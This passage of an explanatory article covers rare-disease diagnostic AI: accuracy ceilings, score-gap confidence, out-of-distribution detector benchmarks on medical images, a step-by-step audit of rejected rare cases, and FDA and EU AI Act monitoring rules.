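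Some diagnostic software ranks diseases from a list of findings, such as seizures and short stature. The rare-disease system studied by Jiang and colleagues keeps the other candidates on screen and endorses its first suggestion only when its confidence is high enough. The number of correct first suggestions limits how accurate the endorsed ones can be, however good the confidence score is.

Suppose the first suggestion is correct for a share *p* of *N* patients, and the system endorses it for a share *c* of them. There are *pN* correct suggestions in total and *cN* endorsements, so the number of correct endorsements can't exceed either. Dividing by the number of endorsements gives

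$$\text{accuracy}\le\frac{\min(cN,\,pN)}{cN}=\min\left(1,\frac{p}{c}\right)$$

Jiang and colleagues tested eight small language models that a hospital could run on its own computers. For ultra-rare diseases, which affect fewer than one person in 100,000, the best model ranked the correct disease first in only 4.6% of cases, or about 46 of every 1,000 patients. If a confidence rule accepted its answers for 100 of those 1,000 patients, at most 46 of the accepted answers could be correct. No confidence rule can therefore reach 50% accuracy at 10% coverage with these models, because that requires a base accuracy of at least 5%.

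The comparison also included larger language models and two programs that match a patient's findings with written disease profiles. One was Exomiser, which clinicians already use, and the other was the researchers' own:

| System | Correct first, less rare diseases | Correct first, ultra-rare diseases | Ceiling when answering 10% of ultra-rare cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of eight small models | 39.2% | 4.6% | 46% |
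| Best medical language model | 46.9% | 7.6% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning | 49.5% | 22.4% | 100% |
| Exomiser, findings only | 21.2% | 13.3% | 100% |
| Researchers' profile matcher | 31.4% | 25.6% | 100% |

A system's accuracy on the cases it answers can fall well below the maximum possible. One small model with a base accuracy of 4.2% used its stated confidence to choose which ultra-rare cases to answer. It answered 16% of them, and 18% of its answers were correct, compared with a maximum of 26% at that coverage.

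The ceiling also depends on what counts as success. If the correct disease can appear anywhere in the first five suggestions, only four of the eight small models cannot reach the 50% target. A doctor who reads all five suggestions may therefore still benefit from a system that rarely ranks the correct disease first.

### Judging the first answer and judging the list

A system that ranks diseases has to decide whether its first answer is correct and whether any disease on the list fits the patient. The second decision is a form of outlier detection and can need a different score from the first.

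Jiang and colleagues write the score of disease *d* for patient *x* as

$$s(d\mid x)=b(x)+r(d\mid x)$$

where *b* is a level shared by all diseases for that patient and *r* is specific to the disease. A long list of findings might raise every disease's score, for instance. Subtracting the second-highest score from the highest cancels *b* and leaves only the difference between the two diseases. Here are three invented patients:

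| Patient | First score | Second score | Gap | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 88 | 2 | Two diseases fit almost equally well |
| B | 50 | 35 | 15 | One disease fits clearly better than the rest |
| C | 20 | 5 | 15 | No disease on the list fits well |

Patient A's answer looks safest when judged by the highest score, although the second disease is almost as likely. The gap between the top two scores correctly ranks patient B's answer as safer than A's, but it can't distinguish B from C because subtracting the scores removes the low overall level that made C look unusual.

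Exomiser's results show the benefit for the first decision. Its first suggestion was correct in 13.3% of 939 ultra-rare cases, but in 29.0% of the tenth of cases with the largest gaps. Selecting cases by highest score did not help because too many were tied. Accuracy in the top tenth was between 0% and 4.3%, depending on how the researchers broke the ties. These results are for Exomiser without genetic data, and about seven in ten of the answers selected by gap were still wrong.

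The patient records couldn't test the second decision because the correct disease was always among the candidates. The researchers instead used a program that searched for scientific abstracts relevant to a claim. The gap predicted whether the first result was relevant better than the highest score did, with an AUROC of 83.6% compared with 76.4%. When the researchers hid some abstracts, the gap was the worst of three signals for predicting whether any relevant abstract remained. The weakness therefore exists in at least one system, but its size in rare-disease diagnosis is unknown.

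A hospital can't tell from the scores alone whether to rely on the gap or the highest score. Jiang and colleagues prove this with two imaginary sets of patients that have identical scores and equally many correct first answers. In one set, the first answer is correct when the gap is large, and in the other it is correct when the highest score is large. A hospital can only tell which situation applies from confirmed diagnoses, which are scarce for rare diseases. The researchers estimate that certifying 80% accuracy at 10% coverage would take about 26,600 ultra-rare cases.

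The gap tends to grow with the number of findings, so it also disadvantages patients with short records. With the researchers' profile matcher, none of the 217 patients with one or two findings qualified for an endorsement, compared with 24.6% of those with more than 15. Yet the first suggestion was correct for 19.4% of the patients with one or two findings, compared with 24.0% of those with eight to eleven. As with rare classes in imaging, a single threshold excluded a whole group for whom the predictions were nearly as good.

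### Rice diseases, cats and dogs

*Knowledge-guided multi-task learning with cascade out-of-distribution rejection* (Lyu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier for rice leaf diseases with two rejection stages. The input is still a photograph, but the first stage uses a simple rule about plants instead of a learned score. It rejects a photograph if less than 35% of its pixels have the colours of rice leaves. The second stage predicts the shape, colour and location of the damage and rejects the photograph if any of these differs from an expert table's entry for the predicted disease.

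The researchers tested the system on 1,000 photographs of cats and dogs. It rejected 77.8% of them, but it also wrongly rejected 8.3% of the diseased leaves. The colour rule alone rejected 76.3% of the animals and 7.7% of the leaves, so the second stage added little. The wrongly rejected leaves included close-ups of damaged areas, which contain few healthy-looking pixels.

The second stage is weak because its answers mostly repeat the diagnosis. For 197 of the 218 leaves that the classifier misdiagnosed, the predicted features fully matched the wrong disease. Lyu and colleagues derived the training labels for these features from the disease names, so the predictions contain little independent information.

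Cats and dogs are far outliers, and the four known diseases each have more than 1,300 images. The results are therefore weak evidence of whether the system would accept a rare rice disease or reject an unknown one. The colour rule is a particular concern for rare diseases because one that turned most of a leaf grey could fail it every time, even if the leaf were photographed again.

### Where the lessons from imaging carry over

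In tumour typing, as in imaging, a low score can come from an unknown disease, an unusual form of a known one or a poor sample. But pathologists can investigate the cause by estimating how much tumour the sample contains, examining the tissue under a microscope and sequencing its genes. A skin photograph sent through an app allows far fewer checks unless someone examines the patient.

Class size may also matter less for the brain-tumour classifier than for most image classifiers, because its trees are trained on equal numbers of samples from each class. But the model that calibrates the scores is trained on the full, uneven reference set, which might bring back some of the effect of class size. Capper, Jones and colleagues report sensitivity at the 0.9 cutoff for every class. In a class with eight samples, each sample changes that figure by 12.5 percentage points, so these results can't rule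 out large losses of sensitivity in small classes.

The accuracy ceiling applies to images too. In the *LoGex* study of rare tissue, a standard classifier had an average recall of 44% on the rare classes. If a detector kept 95% of the images in a class with that recall, the classifier could correctly name at most 46% of the images kept. The developer would need a better classifier to fix this, because adjusting the detector wouldn't help.

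Written disease profiles may improve recognition without requiring many more cases, because they let a program recognise a disease from its description even if it has no example patients to learn from. The profile matcher's accuracy fell from 31.4% on less rare diseases to 25.6% on ultra-rare ones, while the best small language model's fell from 39.2% to 4.6%. The 25.6% may be too high, because some profiles and test cases share sources, and a stricter check for this overlap lowered it to 5.2%.

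## How to audit a detector for lost rare cases

A clinic can seldom learn from published tests how many rare cases its detector rejects, because most tests report one figure for all known classes together. The tests are still worth reading because they show which detectors perform poorly on medical images and which flaws in a test can make a poor detector look good.

### What published tests on medical images found

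Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, compared 24 detection scores on three medical tasks, using images from 14 datasets. One classifier recognises dividing cells in tumour tissue, another identifies instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery, and the last looks for Alzheimer's disease in brain MRI scans. The near outliers included other tumour types, instruments from other operations and brains damaged by strokes. Some of the results for near outliers were:

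| Score | AUROC, tissue | AUROC, surgery | AUROC, brain | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, all network layers | 91.84% | 97.11% | 99.46% | 96.14% | 11.97% |
| ViM | 62.67% | 81.14% | 98.40% | 80.74% | 48.79% |
| Mahalanobis distance, final features only | 63.21% | 76.48% | 96.15% | 78.61% | 51.29% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 61.63% | 55.44% | 97.66% | 71.58% | 62.62% |
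| Largest softmax share | 55.90% | 50.16% | 53.50% | 53.19% | 91.71% |
| Energy | 56.85% | 40.18% | 49.39% | 48.81% | 92.33% |

ViM combines energy with a measure of how far an image's features deviate in directions where the training images hardly vary. It did well on brain scans but poorly on tissue. The softmax and energy scores were close to useless on all three tasks. In the surgical videos, the classifier averaged a softmax share of 79% on images it labelled as graspers, a kind of surgical forceps. When it gave the same label to instruments from robotic surgery, which were outliers, it averaged 94%.

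Gutbrod and colleagues warn that the results for the score in the first row may mislead, although they look clearly the best. The score uses the network's early layers, which respond to simple features such as colours and edges, so it detects a different scanner or stain well. It did much worse on a tumour type whose images came from the same scanner and institution as the known images.

This score also distinguished images of tissue taken on the training scanner from images of the same kind of tissue taken on other scanners, with an AUROC of 99.19%. Gutbrod and colleagues count that as a success because a classifier may be unreliable on images from another device. But if a hospital's classifier works well on a second scanner, the detector would still reject nearly every image from that scanner, including those showing rare diseases.

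Far outliers weren't always easier to detect. On the surgical task, ViM's AUROC fell from 81.14% for near outliers to 55.34% for far ones. Some of the far images showed bowel polyps, and the classifier labelled such images "no instrument" with very high confidence. That label is arguably correct, so it's debatable whether missing these images was a mistake.

In *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues (2023) tested detectors for software that outlines lung nodules on CT scans or a type of benign tumour on brain MRI scans. The best of six existing methods had a mean false positive rate (FPR95) of 0.31. A much simpler method, which uses only the number of points in a scan at each brightness level, had a lower rate, 0.25.

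The results varied greatly with the kind of outlier:

| Outliers | Missed by the best existing method | Missed by the brightness method |
|---|---|---|
| CT scans of the head | 0% | 0% |
| CT scans of the liver | 13% | 51% |
| Chest CT scans with COVID-19 | 75% | 54% |
| Chest CT scans from other scanners | 89% | 88% |
| MRI scans with a different brain tumour | 0% | 0% |
| MRI scans from other scanners | 0% | 0% |

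The perfect score on brain tumours probably came from some general difference that made the scans easy to spot, since a count of bright and dark points contains no information about a tumour's shape or position.

The two scanner tests are more worrying because the detector mostly missed the change that ruined the software's output and rejected scans that the software could still handle. Vasiliuk and colleagues measured how well the software's outlines overlapped with those of experts, where 1 is a perfect match. On CT scans from other scanners, the overlap fell from 0.50 to 0.18, and the detector missed 89% of these scans. On MRI scans from other scanners, the overlap fell only from 0.92 to 0.89, but the detector flagged nearly all of them.

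How well a detector finds outliers can depend on the colour of an ink mark. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained skin-lesion classifiers on photographs without ink marks or colour charts, then used photographs containing either as outliers. They compared marks in colours similar to a lesion's, such as red, with marks in other colours, such as black and green. Mahalanobis distance had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink than for black ink.

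They tested 40 detection methods. When the mark was a different colour from the lesions, methods based on the network's internal features lost an average of 7.1 percentage points of AUROC, while methods based on the classifier's output lost 1.5 points. Recolouring the charts digitally gave similar results, so other differences between the photographs didn't cause the effect.

The researchers also added small squares to chest X-rays. Bright squares were easier to detect when the classifier had learned from ordinary X-rays, in which the heart looks bright, and dark squares were easier to detect when the researchers had darkened the hearts in the training images. This contradicts the usual assumption that outliers are easier to detect the less they resemble what the classifier looks for. A clinic that tests its detector only with red ink could overestimate how well it detects black ink.

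### Easy outliers and wrong labels

Testing a detector only on far outliers shows little about how it handles diseases missing from the class list, as MARVEL's results on skin images showed. Azizmalayeri (2026) reports in *Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI* that detectors for tabular medical data also catch obvious outliers but struggle with subtler changes.

Wrong labels can make a detector look worse or better than it is. Suppose 30 test images are labeled dermatofibroma, but three of them show a disease that isn't one of the classifier's classes. A detector that rejects only those three has made no mistakes, yet its measured retention is 90%. If a set of "unknown" diseases contains ten dermatofibromas and the detector rejects them all, the test wrongly counts them as ten outliers caught.

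Both kinds of error occur in ImageNet, the photograph collection behind many detection tests. An earlier project had relabelled its 50,000 validation images and left 2,597 of them without one of the 1,000 known classes. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, examined these again and found:

| Result of the second review | Images |
|---|---|
| Belongs to no known class | 655 |
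| Shows a known class after all | 962 |
| Too ambiguous to decide | 980 |

The earlier annotators had marked 474 of the images as showing no known class, but 197 of those did show one. Specialists could make the same mistake with a disease they rarely see.

The 655 true outliers were also very hard to detect. No combination of classifier and detector had an FPR95 below 51%. People mistook these images for members of a known class when they first labelled the collection, so it isn't surprising that software does too.

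In the review procedure, two annotators judged each image separately, using evidence that included a reverse image search and the known classes that looked most similar. If they disagreed, a third joined them, and they labeled the image only if all three agreed. This procedure would suit a hospital, which could use two dermatologists, a biopsy result and example photographs of the most similar diseases on the list.

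### A known class among the test outliers

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a test on scanned documents that used memos as the outliers. The detector's AUROC was 32.6%, much worse than chance. The network's training data and the detector's examples of normal documents both included memos, so classifying them as familiar was correct. When Balachandran removed the memos from both and retrained the network, AUROC rose to 91.1%.

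Balachandran proposes a way to check, without retraining, whether a model has already seen the supposed outliers. An auditor trains a simple classifier, with the correct labels, to separate them from the known classes. If it separates them almost perfectly while no ordinary detector gets an AUROC above 65%, the model has probably seen them before. The check found 18 of 20 errors of this kind that Balachandran had planted, and it raised one false alarm in 32 clean tests.

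A developer who tests a detector by treating a rare disease as unknown has to remove that disease from the training data first. Otherwise, a detector that correctly accepts the disease will appear to fail.

An auditor can also compare the detector's scores for a rare disease that is a known class with its scores for the other known classes. The two groups should score about equally high, so the AUROC between them should be near 50%. If the other classes score higher in 85% of random pairs, the detector is treating the rare disease much like an outlier. This comparison needs no outliers, but the result will be rough if there are only a few rare cases.

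### Averages that hide the worst case

In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) tested seven detectors for models that classify images by matching them with written class names. They used 17 sets of known classes, including birds, satellite pictures and handwritten digits. Every detector had an FPR95 above 80% on at least one set.

The best detector also changed with the classes and the model. Compared with a simpler score, NegLabel, a detector that compares each image with a long list of unrelated words, lowered FPR95 by 13.1 points on ImageNet but raised it by 38.4 points on handwritten digits. In 7 of 13 tests, switching models changed which detector ranked first. De la Jara and colleagues recommend reporting the worst result as well as the average, and retesting whenever the classes or the model change. None of the datasets they name is medical,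 but the recommendation fits the uneven results in *OpenMIBOOD*.

An auditor may have only one result to report for a rare finding. *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI* (2025) covers 166 combinations of a dataset and a diagnostic task. In 32 of them, fewer than 1% of the X-rays showed the finding, and each of these rare tasks came from a single dataset. A good result on one dataset may not carry over to another hospital.

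### An audit of missed findings on chest X-rays

In *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) made the kind of count that a detector audit needs. They studied classifiers that can report several findings on one chest X-ray, with a separate threshold for each finding. They used no outlier detector, so every miss came from the classifier and its thresholds.

The larger of their two test sets has 78,946 X-rays and 40 possible findings, 13 of them rare. With thresholds chosen to balance missed findings against mistaken ones, the classifier missed 86.6% of the rare findings. Without retraining the classifier, the researchers then chose new thresholds for the rare findings to maximize recall in the worst-served group of patients, while keeping at least 5% of the classifier's reports of each finding correct. The miss rate for rare findings dropped to 74.1%.

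That nearly doubled recall, from 13.4% to 25.9%, but it also tripled the number of rare findings that the software reported. A stricter minimum of 10% gave a smaller improvement at a much lower cost:

| | Original thresholds | At least 10% correct | At least 5% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare findings missed, larger set | 86.6% | 81.1% | 74.1% |
| Rare findings reported per 100 X-rays, larger set | 6.4 | 7.1 | 19.3 |
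| Rare findings missed, smaller set | 47.1% | 31.3% | 26.9% |
| Rare findings reported per 100 X-rays, smaller set | 4.9 | 18.2 | 38.9 |

The training method made less difference. On the larger set, five versions of the classifier missed between 85.1% and 88.8% of rare findings with the original type of threshold. The version trained with group DRO, which helped Jones and colleagues reduce disparities between groups, had the highest miss rate.

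The classifier missed more rare findings in some patient groups than it did on average. In the worst-served age group, it missed 98.3% with the original thresholds and 87.3% with the new ones. In the worst-served insurance group, the new thresholds reduced the miss rate from 90.2% to 81.9%. An outlier detector placed in front of this classifier could only add to these misses.

The smaller set shows how missing records can spoil such a comparison. With the new thresholds, the miss rate was 26.9% overall but only 15.7% for the worse-served sex. The overall rate should fall between the rates for the two sexes. It probably didn't because only 49% of the test images had usable information on the patient's sex, so the comparison left out many of the missed cases. An auditor should therefore report patients with missing information as a separate group.

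### Step one: count every rare case

A local audit starts with a list of patients who had the disease. The list has to come from biopsies, final diagnoses or other records that don't depend on the software. If the auditor searches for cases that the classifier labelled as dermatofibroma, the list will omit those that the detector rejected.

The auditor then runs each case through the system with the threshold that the clinic actually uses, and records whether the image passed and what the classifier called it. Here is an invented result for 30 patients:

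| Dermatofibromas | Cases | Passed the detector | Correctly named | Retention | End-to-end recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic camera | 20 | 19 | 15 | 95% | 75% |
| Phone | 10 | 5 | 3 | 50% | 30% |
| All | 30 | 24 | 18 | 80% | 60% |

The total suggests a moderate problem with the disease, while the separate rows suggest the problem is with phone photographs. If the camera made no difference, a gap this large would appear about 1% of the time. But an auditor who compares twenty pairs of groups should expect one or two misleading gaps, so it's worth checking the finding on new cases before changing the system.

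Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*, give a reason to do this for every small class. They warn that a detector can mistake new cases of an underrepresented class for outliers, and recommend monitoring the scores of such classes when comparing detectors. However, they also suggest using patients with an underrepresented disease as test outliers. A clinic should do that only if the disease isn't on its list of known classes, because a high detection rate for a rare known class is the fault the audit is meant to find.

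### How many cases are enough

Suppose the detector accepts all *n* rare cases in the audit. Its true rejection rate could still be above zero. The upper 95% bound is the rate *r* at which a run of *n* acceptances would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-r)^n=0.05,\qquad r=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

| Rare cases, none rejected | Upper 95% bound on the rejection rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
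| 59 | 5.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

If the detector rejects none of 30 cases, a clinic still can't rule out that it rejects nearly one patient in ten. Lowering the upper bound on the rejection rate to 5% takes 59 cases with no rejections. One rejection among 30 cases raises the bound to 14.9%, and three raise it to about 24%. To keep the bound within 5%, the audit needs 93 cases if the detector rejects one and 124 if it rejects two.

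Even a good detector can fail this test. If its true rejection rate is 2%, it has only a 30% chance of accepting all 59 cases. An auditor who finds one rejection should collect more cases before concluding that the detector is bad.

The clinic needs more cases of each disease if it wants to check many diseases at once. With a simple correction for multiple checks, it needs 122 cases of each disease, with no rejections, to be 95% confident that the rejection rate is within a 5% limit for all 26 classes.

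Each case also has to come from a different patient. Six photographs of one lesion count as one case, because they are likely to pass or fail together. Images that the developer used for training or setting the threshold don't count, since the detector has already been adjusted to them.

A hospital that sees five cases a year would need almost 12 years to collect 59. It can search its archive or ask other hospitals for images, but should report each source separately in case the cameras differ. If it still has only 12 cases, it should report how many were accepted and the range of possible rates, which will be wide. The bound also assumes that the audited cases are typical of future ones, so 59 textbook examples of a disease show little about how the detector handles its unusual forms.

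### Step two: count missed outliers by kind

A clinic could accept every rare case by switching the detector off, so the audit also has to measure how well the detector rejects the inputs it is supposed to stop. This measurement should use the same threshold as step one, so that the results describe the system that patients encounter.

Zadorozhny and colleagues suggest choosing outliers that a hospital might really receive. They used intensive-care records from Amsterdam and a model that predicts whether a patient will die or return to intensive care after discharge. Their test groups included patients on ventilators, patients still several days from discharge and patients with COVID-19. Three of their detectors had AUROCs above 70% for confirmed COVID-19 patients, and another reached more than 90%.

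For a skin clinic, useful groups would be:

- diseases that aren't on the class list
- photographs from cameras on which the classifier performs badly
- blurred or badly lit photographs
- lesions with ink marks or rulers, in several colours
- pictures of something other than skin

The auditor should report the share missed in each group separately. Suppose the detector catches all of 100 carpet photographs but only 20 of 100 unlisted diseases. The combined detection rate of 60% describes neither group, and it would rise if the auditor added more carpet photographs.

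A hundred outliers from a group are enough for a rough estimate of how often the detector misses that group. If it misses half of them, the true miss rate is probably between 40% and 60%. That estimate may be too imprecise to choose between two similar detectors, but a sample this size will show whether a detector accepts nearly every unlisted disease.

### Step three: have experts label a random sample of rejections

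The list of confirmed cases in step one can be incomplete, because a patient whose image the system rejected may never have received a diagnosis. Experts can find some of these patients by examining the rejected images.

The sample should be random. Zadorozhny and colleagues recommend that medical experts inspect the inputs with the most extreme scores, along with the features that contributed most to those scores. This can show what the detector reacts to, including anything irrelevant. But it can't show how often the detector is wrong, because an input showing a rare disease that scores just below the threshold would not be among the most extreme.

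In the hypothetical clinic with 580 flagged images, a random sample of 100 would contain about ten cases of the rare disease, and experts would need five hours to review it at three minutes per image. If they find exactly ten cases, they can estimate that the detector rejected 58 patients with the disease, with a plausible range of about 28 to 102. If another 40 patients with the disease passed the detector, retention is about 41%, with a plausible range of 28% to 59%.

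A random sample of rejections can contain no rare cases even when the detector has rejected many of them. If 59 random rejections include none, the disease could still make up 5% of the 580 rejections, or 29 patients, which would be a large loss for a disease with 100 patients a year. The sample therefore works better as a check on the records than as a replacement for them.

The experts should label the images without seeing the detector's score or the classifier's suggestion, because either could influence them. They should also see the patient's later test results where possible. Some images will remain ambiguous, and the auditor should count these separately instead of assigning them to whichever class seems closest.

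### Step four: repeat the audit after a change

The hospital can check a new model fairly easily by running its archived rare cases through both the old and new versions. This comparison is more sensitive than two separate audits because each case serves as its own control. Suppose the new version rejects four cases that the old one accepted, and accepts none that the old one rejected. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that lopsided would happen by chance one time in eight. This is weak evidence of a decline, but the developer can investigate the four images.

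Auditing for a new camera is harder, because the archive contains no images from it. The hospital could keep the old camera for a few months and photograph each patient with both. It should do this for longer with patients who have a rare disease, because they provide few comparisons.

The detector also needs a new audit when the threshold, the class list, the phone software that processes photographs or the patient population changes. Zadorozhny and colleagues note that medical models can lose much of their accuracy on data collected a couple of years after the training data, because treatments, patient populations or recording practices have changed. Audits at fixed intervals would catch changes that nobody announced.

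### What US and EU rules require

In the United States, a manufacturer can describe future updates to an AI device in a predetermined change control plan and submit it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the manufacturer of an approved device can then make changes that follow the plan without a further application, if the device remains safe and effective. The plan includes performance requirements for the changes, so a manufacturer could add a minimum retention for each rare disease.

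The FDA's final guidance on these plans for AI devices, published in August 2025, is not binding. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) advises manufacturers to set testing and monitoring protocols for each update they foresee.

A broader FDA draft guidance from January 2025 covers monitoring of AI devices after release. The agency plans to finalise it, according to MedTech Dive and the FDA's own list of planned guidances. The FDA has also asked the public how manufacturers should measure performance in clinical use. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* notes that the questions cover review by human experts, which step three requires.

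Articles 72 and 73 of the EU AI Act require manufacturers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after sale and report serious incidents. Many medical devices that use AI fall into this category. The law firm Taylor Wessing points out that these duties add to those in the EU's medical-device regulations.

Summaries disagree about when the monitoring duties begin for medical devices. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement*, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 with a grace period. Taylor Wessing gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for the high-risk requirements, including monitoring. Another Digital Policy Alert entry gives 2 August 2026 as the date Articles 72 and 73 began to apply to the group of products that includes medical devices. A manufacturer should check the adopted law, and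 until then it is safer to assume the earlier date.

According to a Council of the EU document, the 2025 Omnibus proposal would also have dropped the requirement for a standard monitoring plan. Without a standard plan, manufacturers have more freedom to choose what they measure. A manufacturer could carefully monitor overall retention for years without noticing that its detector rejects most dermatofibromas. A hospital that buys such a system can ask for a contract that requires the manufacturer to report rejection counts by disease.
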